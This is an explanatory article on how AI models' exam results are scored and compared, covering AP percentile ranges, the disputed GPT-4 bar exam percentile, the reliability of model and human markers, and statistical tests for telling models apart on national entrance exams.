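Everyone who gets a 4 on an AP exam is tied, so a 4 corresponds to a range of percentiles. The bottom of the range is the percentage of candidates who got a 1, 2 or 3, and the top also includes those who got a 4. In OpenAI's table, a 4 covers the 43rd to 59th percentiles in Calculus BC and the 74th to 89th in US History. About 41% of candidates therefore got the top score of 5 in Calculus BC, compared with 11% in US History.

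Part of the difference comes from who takes the exams. College Board's *AP Score Changes* (2024) describes Chemistry as attracting a self-selecting group of advanced students, and groups Calculus BC with it. US History candidates are more mixed. In 2022, those who got a 5 averaged 1311 on a preliminary version of the SAT, and those who got a 1 averaged 956. The rest of the difference comes from each subject's grade boundaries.

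AP candidates are also a stronger group than the college students whose courses the exams imitate. US History candidates who scored a 2 averaged 1084 on the same preliminary test, while college students who earned an A or A+ in the introductory course had averaged 1058. A score at a low percentile among AP candidates might therefore be near the middle among college students.

OpenAI's chart of exam results plots the lower end of each percentile range "to be conservative", which OpenAI warned produces odd results for AP exams. GPT-4's 5 in Biology, the highest possible grade, appears at the 85th percentile. By the same rule, a perfect Calculus BC paper would appear at the 59th percentile, below GPT-3.5's 4 in US History.

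The rule also makes it hard to tell how much one model improves on another. In Physics 2, the plotted percentile rises from 30 for GPT-3.5 to 66 for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5's grade of 3 covers the 30th to the 66th percentile and GPT-4's grade of 4 covers the 66th to the 84th, so the true gain could be anything from almost zero to 54 points.

### Comparing AP results across years

College Board has kept revising its grade standards since the 2022 change in English Literature. Its *2025 AP Exams* (2025) lists nine subjects that went through the newer, evidence-based process that year. In English Language, the share of candidates scoring 3 or higher rose from 55% to 74% in one year. The table compares the ranges in the GPT-4 report with those implied by the rounded grade shares in College Board's *2026 AP Score Distributions* (2026).

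| Grade | Percentile range in the GPT-4 report | Range among 2026 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 in Calculus BC | 43rd–59th | 32nd–54th |
| 4 in Chemistry | 71st–88th | 54th–85th |
| 4 in US History | 74th–89th | 49th–86th |
| 2 in English Language | 14th–44th | 10th–25th |
| 2 in English Literature | 8th–22nd | 11th–27th |

In US History, a new grade boundary lowered the percentile range for a 4. College Board reported that in 2023, the year before the change, 10.6% of candidates got a 5 and 14.8% got a 4, so a 4 ran from the 75th to the 89th percentile. In 2024, it reported that 12.8% got a 5 and 33.3% got a 4, so a 4 ran from the 54th to the 87th. If the two groups of candidates were about equally able, most answers that earned a 4 under the old boundary would have earned a 4 again, but OpenAI's rule would have plotted them 21 points lower. Many answers that would once have earned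 a 3 now also get a 4, so a newer model's 4 may be a weaker performance than GPT-3.5's.

The Calculus BC range has also moved without any listed change in standards, perhaps because the mix of candidates changed. Grades were not especially steady under the older panels either. College Board cites Spanish Language, where the share of candidates scoring 3 or higher rose from 56% in 2013 to 89% in 2014, and physics, where it fell from 60% to 37% a year later.

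Critics suspect that the new grades are more generous. Education Next's *Grade Inflation Sends AP Test Scores Soaring* quotes John Moscatiello, a teacher, who asked whether College Board was tying AP scores to inflating college grades. College Board denies that the process aims to match college grades, and a reply in Education Next, *AP Exams Are as Rigorous as Ever*, says the questions have become neither easier nor harder. Palazoglu (2026), in *New College Board Scoring System for Advanced Placement (AP) Exams*, reported the concerns of three University of California faculty committees. They thought the new method was probably more robust than small panels but wanted better evidence that it was valid and consistent, and they advised campuses to check whether their AP credit rules still made sense.

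This dispute is about what a grade is worth. A percentile range is calculated only from the share of candidates who received each grade, so it is correct for its own year whichever side is right. But ranges from different years aren't comparable, because two models' percentiles can be compared only if they are based on the same exam paper and the same candidates.

### The bar exam: one score, several percentiles

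OpenAI's best-known percentile was for the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that many American states use. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer practical tasks. Most of these states require between 260 and 270 points to pass. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298, around the top 10% of test-takers, and that GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%.

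Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th percentile came from. OpenAI's report lists sources for its other percentiles but none for this one, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who had run the exam for OpenAI mentioned one only in a footnote to their draft paper, citing a chart from "a recent exam administration". Keeping the score of 298 fixed, Martínez worked out the percentile against four groups:

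| Comparison group | Basis of the estimate | Overall | Multiple choice | Written half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | Illinois chart, February 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | Illinois chart, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | National average and a normal curve | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | The same curve above the pass mark | 45th | 69th | 15th |

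The February and July figures come from percentile charts that Illinois published for its own bar exam before it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. Scores are converted to the Uniform Bar Exam scale, but the conversion is approximate because the two exams were similar but not identical. February candidates are a weaker group because most of them are retaking the exam after failing it. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-time candidates. The median converted score was about 264 in February 2019 and 282 in July 2018.

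July also includes repeaters, at an estimated 23% of candidates nationally. To remove them, Martínez had to reconstruct the scores of first-time candidates from a few published numbers. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8. The examiners scale the written half to have about the same average and spread, so Martínez assumed an average total of 287.6. He also assumed that the totals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate:

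$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Here $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ is the average, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the pass mark and the average, found by matching the observed failure rate to a normal curve. Martínez's percentile table implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. That puts GPT-4's score of 298 at 0.3 standard deviations above the average, or the 62nd percentile. The estimate changes only slightly, to the 64th percentile, if the standard deviation is 30.

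For the comparison with people who passed, Martínez removed every total below 270, the most common pass mark. If $F(s)$ is the share of first-time candidates who score below $s$, GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is

$$\frac{F(298) - F(270)}{1 - F(270)}$$

Martínez's figures of 62% and 31% give 0.31 divided by 0.69, or the 45th percentile. That agrees with the paper's main table and results section, but its abstract and discussion give about the 48th. The 48th is most likely left over from an earlier draft. According to a footnote, a previous version estimated the standard deviation from Illinois data, and the abstract of the version on the preprint site SSRN, also titled *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gives the 63rd percentile for first-time candidates and the 48th for those who passed. A standard deviation of about 31 reproduces both figures.

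The 15th percentile for the written half is the least reliable number in the table. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam, but a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. Martínez calls the assumption implausible but expects the errors in the two halves to balance out. Excluding candidates who passed despite weak essays probably makes GPT-4's written percentile somewhat too low.

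### The original researchers' reply

Two of the researchers who ran the exam, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, defended the 90th-percentile figure. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they thought had set law students back.

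Neither reason answers the objection about February. Discarding high essay scores changes GPT-4's mark but not the group it is compared with. The July chart Martínez used also dates from before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain why one chart gives the 90th percentile and the other the 68th. The claim was accurate for the people who sat the Illinois exam in February 2019, but few readers of "top 10% of test takers" would have guessed that most of those people had already failed the exam.

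Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that the final version of their paper would correct misunderstandings. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4's 75.7% on multiple choice with a student average of 68%. The main text compares its total score of 297 with the states' pass marks but gives no overall percentile. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the conclusion that it passed is much more secure than the ranking.

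### Was the score itself right?

Martínez reran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. The prompt affected the score more than chance did. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with a one-line instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% with solved examples and the best settings. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles for this half of the exam.

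The written half is more doubtful. Two of the researchers marked GPT-4's answers by comparing them with "representative good answers" from real candidates, which Maryland's examiners had published without scores. Martínez points out that official markers have a detailed point sheet for each question, are trained to apply it, and first mark a shared set of 30 essays blind to check that they agree. The researchers did none of this. They also gave GPT-4 each question one part at a time, lightly reworded, because it wrote fuller answers that way.

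Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official process. They debated each mark, tried to err on the low side, and showed samples to other lawyers, who gave the same marks or higher. These steps make a badly inflated score less likely, but they don't show how the marks correspond to the official scale.

The paper's conversion of written marks to points may also differ from the examiners'. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, on both the essays and the practical tasks, and the researchers gave it exactly 70% of the points for each (84 of 120 and 56 of 80). Examiners instead scale written marks to match the multiple-choice scores. If the researchers only multiplied by 70%, their total of 140 for the written half is not on the same scale as the human scores, and it could as easily be too low as too high.

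An error in GPT-4's written score could change its percentile substantially without changing whether it passed. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would be at about the 24th percentile among first-time candidates instead of the 42nd. He finds a lower score plausible because GPT-4 did much worse on other writing tests, such as the GRE essays, where it scored at about the 54th percentile.

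### Choosing a group, and ranking a model at all

The examiners could settle most of the argument about February and July by publishing the scores of first-time candidates. Nobody would then need the Illinois charts or an assumed bell curve. Anyone quoting a percentile would still have to choose a comparison group that suits the question. First-time candidates are the natural group for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates, while candidates who passed are a better group for comparing it with new lawyers.

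Ranking a model among people assumes that the exam measures the same thing in both, and neither perfect data nor a different group of people can make that true. Martínez argues that the bar exam is closed-book for humans but effectively open-book for GPT-4, because it was trained on so much text. People also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, since a higher score rarely helps a lawyer's career. A candidate who stopped studying once a pass looked safe may rank below GPT-4 despite knowing no less law than a more anxious classmate.

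GPT-4's results show how a single overall rank can mislead. Martínez expects people's scores on the two halves of the exam to be closely related, so a candidate at the 62nd percentile overall would usually be near that rank on both. GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile overall, but at the 79th on multiple choice and the 42nd on the written half, which is closer to what lawyers do at work. A law firm that used the overall figure to judge GPT-4's legal writing would have overestimated it by 20 percentile points.

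## How are written answers marked, and how reliable are the marks?

Marking an essay or a proof takes judgment, and the doubts about GPT-4's bar exam essays were about the marking. Evaluators have used five methods to mark written answers. A script can check for an exact match with the right answer, or software can measure how similar the answer is to a reference text. A model judge, which is a language model that marks another model's written answers, can apply a rubric. Evaluators can also hire people to mark the answers, or submit them to examiners who are already marking a real exam.

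A marker can be wrong in two ways. One who takes five marks off every script distorts a model's grade but still puts the scripts in the right order. A marker can also give the right marks on average but put the scripts in the wrong order, which makes it hard to tell which of two models did better. Researchers measure how well two markers agree about order with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if their rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

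### Exact matches and similar words

In their September 2026 study of Greek exams, Kyriazi and colleagues used exact matching to mark "structured" questions, which ask for a word or short phrase. Exact matching gives no credit for effort, but it can reject a correct answer because of its form. On the withheld school-entrance papers, Qwen3-32B scored 12% on structured questions with no solved examples and 60% with five solved examples. These papers had only five structured questions, but the examples can't have taught the model much Greek, so they probably helped it answer in the expected form.

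On the Panhellenic papers, the same kind of prompt had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering its structured score from 11.9% to 0.4%. In one Latin question, the model filled a gap in a Greek sentence with the English word "genitive". This was wrong because the noun was an indirect object, but a correct answer in English would presumably have scored zero too.

For longer answers, the team tried BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. A language model turns each token of the reference solution and of the answer into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. If the reference has $n$ tokens with vectors $x_i$ and the answer has $m$ tokens with vectors $y_j$, all scaled to length 1, then

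$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_j\, x_i \cdot y_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_i\, x_i \cdot y_j \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is high if everything in the reference has a close counterpart in the answer, $P$ is high if everything in the answer has a close counterpart in the reference, and $F$ combines them.

This formula doesn't measure whether the answer is right. In one school-entrance problem, Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. Orpheus gives Hypatia enough to double her share, which leaves him with three more than she has. Asked how many each had at first, Llama answered 15 and 12, but the correct answer is 21 and 6. BERTScore gave Llama's answer 0.71 out of 1, presumably because the names, the candies and the numbers 15 and 12 all appear in the reference solution, where 15 and 12 are the amounts after the gift.

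The team also had a model judge mark the open answers. The two methods gave very different results on the public Panhellenic papers:

| Model | BERTScore | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| KriKri-8B | 64.8% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 30.8% |

BERTScore separates the four models by only three points and ranks Qwen last. The judge's ranking is much more believable because it puts Llama last, as the multiple-choice results do.

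### A model judge with a rubric

The judge was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. It was prompted to act as a strict Greek examiner, compare each answer with the reference solution, and give a mark of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The mathematics rubric gives 0.75 for a correct method with a small arithmetic slip, and 0.25 for a wrong method that includes a correct formula or first step.

Kyriazi and colleagues found that the judge sometimes gave 0.25 for effort alone. One Ancient Greek question asks which word in a passage of Plato the pronoun σφεῖς ("they") refers to. Gemma-4-26B answered that the pronoun meant "only" and referred to knowledge, then summarized Plato's argument about education. The judge noted that the answer was wrong and did not address the question, but gave it 0.25 for partly understanding the passage.

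If a share $u$ of a model's answers deserve zero but get 0.25, its score rises by $0.25u$, or five percentage points when $u$ is a fifth. The judge did sometimes give zero. Llama's open mathematics score was 19.5%, but it would have been at least 25% if every answer had received 0.25 or more, so at least 22% of the answers must have got zero.

The judge also made a mistake on the candy problem. It gave Llama zero, which is defensible, but its explanation wrongly stated that 15 and 12 met none of the problem's conditions. They add up to 27 and differ by three, as the amounts after the gift should. A teacher might have given 0.25 for that, although Llama showed no working. The study reports no sample marked by teachers, so it is unclear how much the judge's errors raised or lowered the scores overall.

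### One subject, three scores

The Ancient Greek results show how much a subject score depends on the type of question and the way it is marked:

| Model | Closed (45 items) | Structured (16 items) | Open (131 items) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 28.8% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.9% | 46.0% | 65.5% |
| KriKri-8B | 51.1% | 21.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 20.0% | 35.3% |

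In Ancient Greek, Qwen scores 76% on closed questions, 29% on structured questions and 65% on open questions. Guessing helps on closed questions. If they were all true-or-false, correcting for guessing would lower Qwen's score from 75.6% to 51%. On structured questions, guessing earns almost nothing and the form of the answer matters. On open questions, the judge can give partial credit. The gaps between the scores don't isolate the effect of marking, because the questions differ too.

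Which model scores higher also depends on the question format. Qwen leads Gemma by three questions in the closed format, Gemma leads by about three in the structured format, and the two are nearly tied on open questions. When all 192 items are weighted equally, Gemma scores 64.7% and Qwen 64.2%.

In mathematics, Qwen did better on open questions than on closed ones, scoring 88.9% against 52.1% on the school-entrance papers. Kyriazi and colleagues suggest that larger models can set out the reasoning but struggle to use it to choose an option. A simpler explanation is that the closed prompt asked only for the letter or number of an option, so Qwen apparently had to answer without writing out any working. In AGIEval, GPT-4 scored 30 points lower on SAT Math under that restriction.

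### Checking judges against teachers

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* compared a model judge with teachers. The study collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer each one under eight prompts. Judged by the most common result across the prompts, GPT-4 was right on 65.8% of questions and GPT-3.5 on 52.2%. GPT-4 answered 85.1% of questions correctly under at least one prompt.

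The models gave 33,904 answers to the 2,119 open questions, too many for people to mark, so GPT-4 marked them. For each answer, GPT-4 received the question and the course's solution, and chose one of four labels, ranging from "correct" (1) to "wrong answer" (0), with the two in between worth 0.66 and 0.33. To test GPT-4's marking, 28 members of the teaching staff marked 3,732 of the answers on the same scale. They spent about five minutes on each answer and did not know which model or prompt had produced it.

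On average, GPT-4's marks were only 2.75 percentage points higher than the teachers', but the two often disagreed. The gap within a single course averaged 8.5 points and reached 26, and GPT-4 and the teachers chose the same label for fewer than half of the answers. GPT-4 rarely used the lowest label. When teachers called an answer wrong, 74% of the time it chose "mostly incorrect", which is worth a third of the marks. It also gave full marks less often than the teachers did, which partly offset this leniency.

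Errors like these can change a comparison. Teachers gave GPT-4's answers an average of 63.5% when the model was prompted to reason step by step and 68.3% when it was also prompted to assess its first attempt. The judge gave 70.9% and 67.7%, which reverses the order. An evaluator with only the judge's marks would therefore have picked the first prompt, although the averages are uncertain by seven to nine points and the reversal could be chance.

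Newer models are better at marking short questions. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 as judges. One test used GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from English school exams (GCSE and A-level) and university textbooks. Three people at Durham University marked the same answers. The table compares the average of the five models' marks with the human majority mark.

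| Reference given to the judges | Average error, share of available marks | Spearman's correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| Deliberately false solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |

The individual human markers differed from the majority by 5.1% on average, so the judges came fairly close when they had a correct solution. When they had a false solution, with an error such as a reversed sign or a number ten times too large, the judges often gave correct answers almost no marks, which means they relied on the reference instead of checking the physics. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key, such as the shifted answers that the Taiwanese team caught, would therefore lead even a good judge to give wrong marks.

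Longer physics answers are harder to mark. When the judges marked answers to 771 university exam questions without solutions, their marks had correlations of between 0.61 and 0.69 with those of the lecturers who had set the questions. For handwritten physics exams, *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports strong agreement on total scores, but the AI gave partial credit more readily than the examiners did, particularly for diagrams and conceptual reasoning. In one olympiad selection exam, the AI and the examiners had the same top five candidates, but in a different order.

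### Essays

Essays are the hardest case for model judges. Yeadon and colleagues had five people and the five models mark scripts that each contained five short essays on topics in physics, such as the debate between Kuhn and Popper. The human average was 66.3 out of 100, and the models' was 52.4. Giving the models five sample scripts with their marks raised their average to 64.0, and their combined mark for a typical script was then within 3.2 points of the human average. But their ranking of the scripts still bore almost no relation to the human ranking, so the samples had apparently taught them what marks people usually give but not which essays deserved higher marks.

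The human markers didn't agree on the order either. The average correlation between two of them was 0.054, and only about 3.5% of the variation in their marks reflected consistent differences between scripts. If a single marker has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ markers has reliability of roughly

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.035$ and $k = 5$, this is 0.15. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average would be at most about $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 0.39. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence that the models can't rank essays, because a comparison with such unreliable human marks would be unlikely to detect that ability.

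Human markers usually agree more closely than this. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites older British studies in which correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory psychology units and from 0.47 to 0.72 on exam answers. In the GAOKAO-Eval benchmark, teachers also disagreed over models' gaokao answers.

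Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 real psychology assignments from three British universities. The best model's correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge but 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. All three models gave about 12 points too many to work that people had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to first-class work (70 or above). A ten-point difference between two human marks corresponded to only about three points in the models' marks. If models mark machine-written essays in the same way, strong and weak models will look more alike than they are.

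Using several judges did little to fix this. When markers' errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average correlation $r$ with each other, the error in the mean of $n$ markers is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}}$$

If one marker's typical error is $\sigma$, averaging the marks of three independent markers reduces it to $0.58\sigma$. The three models' errors were correlated at about 0.76 even after allowing for the human mark, so averaging their marks reduces the error only to $0.92\sigma$, or by 8%. The models gave almost identical marks when they marked the same work again, but this consistency doesn't show that the marks are right. Giving the models the university's full rubric didn't improve any model's accuracy, and it made Gemini's worse.

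### GPT-4's English essays

OpenAI hired one or two contractors who had marked the relevant exam before to grade each set of GPT-4's essays. In AP English Language, GPT-4's written score of 52.8% corresponds to 9.5 points out of 18. The half point suggests that two raters' marks were averaged for at least one essay. OpenAI's report doesn't give the separate marks, so readers can't tell how closely the raters agreed.

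GPT-4's 2 in English Literature depends heavily on these raters. A one-point difference between two markers on an essay is ordinary. One more point on each of the three essays would have raised GPT-4's composite from 54% to 63%, above RemNote's range for a 3 under the newer standard, and one point fewer on each would have lowered it to 45%.

The 2 in English Language is more reliable because GPT-4 also got only 24 of the 45 multiple-choice questions right, and that score doesn't depend on a rater. The contractors probably weren't simply hostile to machine-written prose either, because under the same procedure GPT-4 earned full marks on the written section of Art History and 95.5% in US History, though different people may have marked those exams.

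The scores of 2 are reasonable evidence that an early GPT-4, with one attempt per question and a top-scoring GRE essay in the prompt, wrote mediocre English essays. They can't show how well it would have written with a better prompt or a second attempt. Differences between markers could also have hidden a small improvement over GPT-3.5. OpenAI doesn't report whether the contractors knew that a machine had written the essays, or whether they marked them alongside students' essays.

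### AI scripts in a real exam

A University of Reading study had both of those safeguards. In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues created 33 fake student accounts and submitted 63 scripts by GPT-4 to take-home exams in five psychology modules (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers, academic staff and trained PhD students, did not know about the experiment and also had 1,134 real submissions to mark. Three exams asked for four short answers, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers submitted GPT-4's text almost unchanged.

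Markers flagged four of the 63 GPT-4 scripts for possible misconduct and missed the other 94%. The unflagged scripts scored a little more than five percentage points above the students' work, or just over half a degree class. Only 16% of student submissions beat the typical GPT-4 script in their module.

This is better evidence than a set of contractors' marks, because the same people marked GPT-4 and the students under the same conditions. A generally harsh marker would have lowered both sets of marks. But only one person graded each script, and a moderator then read a sample along with any failing or flagged work. If the markers and moderators all favoured fluent prose, this process would not have corrected for it. The students could use notes and the internet, and some had probably used AI, so GPT-4 was not being compared with unaided students.

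Scarfe and colleagues also calculated how often GPT-4's scripts would outperform a random group of the same number of student scripts, and got 83.4%. That figure appears to be a simple average across five modules, with nearly 100% in four and 19% in the fifth, the only final-year module. The team thought the low result was consistent with GPT-4 being weaker at abstract reasoning. But they submitted only three GPT-4 essays for that module, and two low marks are enough to pull down the median of three.

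## Can exam scores still tell one model from another?

Even if the markers make no mistakes, two models' scores may not show which model is better. The exam may be too easy for both of them. When most test-takers score near the maximum, the scores reveal less about differences in ability, which is called the ceiling effect. The exam may also be too short. Its questions are a small sample of those the examiners could have set, and a different sample would have given each model a slightly different score, a variation called sampling error.

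Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of all such questions right. On an exam with $n$ questions, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the score will usually fall within two standard errors of $p$. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, that means about nine points either way on 74 questions, but little more than one point on 4,515.

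This formula wrongly gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, as if the model could never get a question wrong. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), models from late 2025, including ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, got full or nearly full marks in quantum and classical mechanics, so their standard errors were zero or close to it. The researchers rightly concluded that the questions could no longer measure how good these models were.

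### Is 74 out of 74 better than 71?

In Jung's trial on the November 2026 CSAT, where Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 questions right, the free version of Perplexity got 71. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect score is $p^{74}$. That chance is 5% when

$$p = 0.05^{1/74} \approx 0.96$$

so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 96%. Perplexity's 71 out of 74 is also 96%.

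Because both systems answered the same questions, there is a more direct test. Only three questions separate them. If the two were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to favor one as the other. The chance that all $d$ such questions favor the same system is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

which is 25% for three questions. To bring it below the usual 5% threshold, a system has to miss at least six questions on an exam where its rival misses none, however long the exam is.

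The same test works for the previous year's mathematics exam. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, tested 24 models on the exam from November 2025. (Korea names the exam after the year candidates enter university.) They digitized all 46 questions within two hours of the official release and included only models that were already out. GPT-5 scored 82.6 (38 correct answers) at its lowest reasoning effort and 100 (all 46) with more. The small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7 (44 correct).

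| Perfect score | Compared with | Questions | Missed | Chance if equally good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | gpt-oss-20B | 46 | 2 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Perplexity, free version | 74 | 3 | 25% |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 46 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ChatGPT, free version, mathematics only | 46 | 14 | 0.01% |

Free ChatGPT's score of 32 out of 46 in mathematics therefore reflects a real gap, although the test doesn't show what caused it. The best Korean model's deficit of more than 35 marks on the November 2026 exam, mentioned earlier, is also too large to be chance. If no question carries more than four marks, as in the mathematics section, the model must have missed at least nine questions.

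A perfect score is weaker evidence of a model's accuracy when it is the best of several runs. Pyeon and colleagues tested models that accept images under six combinations of input format and prompt language, and the GPT-5 models got full marks under only some of them. A model with a true accuracy of 96% has about a 15% chance of a perfect score on 46 questions. It would have a 63% chance of at least one perfect score in six independent attempts. The real figure is lower because every attempt used the same questions.

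Faulty questions also make small gaps between the top scores less reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found 2% of questions in the mathematics part of MMLU and 42% of those in GSM8K to be invalid. Official exam papers probably contain far fewer faulty questions, but a single conversion error in 74 questions would account for a third of the gap between Claude and Perplexity.

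### Twenty models on Brazilian exams

A longer test with a wide range of models gives a clearer ranking. In August 2025, Godoy ran twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on Alvorada-Bench, the set of 4,515 Brazilian multiple-choice questions without pictures. Scores ranged from 60.5% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 94.6% for O3 Pro, a gap far larger than sampling error could produce. But O3 Pro and O3 were effectively tied, separated by only 0.08 percentage points, or about four questions.

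Average scores across the twenty models depended heavily on the exam:

| Exam | Questions | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ENEM | 1,629 | 86.2% |
| University of Campinas | 716 | 86.1% |
| FUVEST (University of São Paulo) | 1,303 | 82.1% |
| ITA (aeronautical engineering) | 720 | 68.1% |
| IME (military engineering) | 147 | 61.4% |

The subjects differed even more. The models averaged 93.9% in Human Sciences, so a perfect score would have been only about six points above average. In mathematics they averaged 62.7%, while O3 scored 93.8% and DeepSeek Reasoner 93.7%. Mathematics therefore accounted for much of the gap between the models trained to reason at length and the others, but it couldn't separate O3 from DeepSeek Reasoner. The IME scores are less precise than the rest, because a model near the average there has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

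These results are now over a year old, and newer models have less room to improve. According to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026), the company LifePrompt tested ChatGPT on the national exam subjects usually taken by applicants to one University of Tokyo humanities program. It scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026. When scores are near the maximum, the proportional drop in marks lost is a better guide to improvement than the number of points gained. The share of marks lost fell by about three-quarters in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026, although the yearly gain shrank from 25 points to 6.

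Scores combined across subjects are also more useful for comparing models. Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* reports scores out of 100 on the 2026 national exam of 96.9 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 91.4 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, against an estimated human average of 58.1. Gemini lost nearly three times as many marks as GPT. A gap of 5.5 points could easily be chance on a 74-question exam, but it is much more convincing over fifteen subjects, which together probably contain several hundred questions.

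### The same exam with different winners

Two prep-school companies graded AI answers to the University of Tokyo's own 2026 papers, and their rankings disagree. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 out of 550 in the science stream in the trial by LifePrompt and the prep school Kawaijuku, just behind the 503 mentioned earlier for ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Thinking). Claude Opus 4.5 also passed. But *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026), a press release from Nagase (ナガセ), which runs the Toshin prep schools, ranks Claude first, Gemini second and GPT third in both sciences and humanities.

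Nagase used newer versions of Claude and Gemini, which alone may explain the difference. Its staff also wrote their own model answers, mark allocations and grading criteria on the day of the exam. Kawaijuku's scores for GPT and Gemini differ by only seven marks, or 1.3% of the total, and different markers could plausibly reverse their order. In Nagase's trial, all three models got full marks in humanities mathematics, so that paper did not affect their order.

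China's most detailed newspaper trial of 2026 has similar problems. *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), from Guangzhou's Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), reports how eight models did on the June gaokao. Each model answered once, with reasoning at the highest setting, and two experienced teachers independently marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first in the physics stream with 708 out of 750. Spark X2 was the only model to score above 700 in the history stream.

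The blind marking makes this better evidence than most newspaper trials, but the newspaper warned that its exam papers might not match the originals exactly, because it had pieced them together by comparing several versions circulating online. It also couldn't get the full Guangdong geography paper, so it used Shandong's, which affects the history-stream totals but not the physics ones. All the models answered the same questions, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with Guangdong's students. The newspaper used the models through their public websites and doesn't mention blocking web search.

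The eight models' essay marks were close, ranging from 53 out of 60 for GLM-5.2 to 57 for Qwen 3.7 Max. Qwen lost one mark for length and two for a weak ending and an ordinary central idea. GLM lost seven, mostly for familiar examples, thin detail and shallow argument. Each model wrote only one essay, and the newspaper doesn't report how far the two teachers disagreed. Given how much markers differ on essays elsewhere, a four-mark range is weak evidence for ranking the models.

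### Where scores still separate models

Size still matters on some exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian law exams, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores by 14.3 points on a postgraduate admission test and by 19.8 on the exam for Delhi's junior judges. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model from Google, fell short of those scores by 18.8 and 51.4 points. But a small model isn't always far behind. In Korea, gpt-oss-20B missed only two questions. Larger open models are closer still. On the Chinese school papers in *LiveK12Bench*, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 were only slightly behind the leading closed models.

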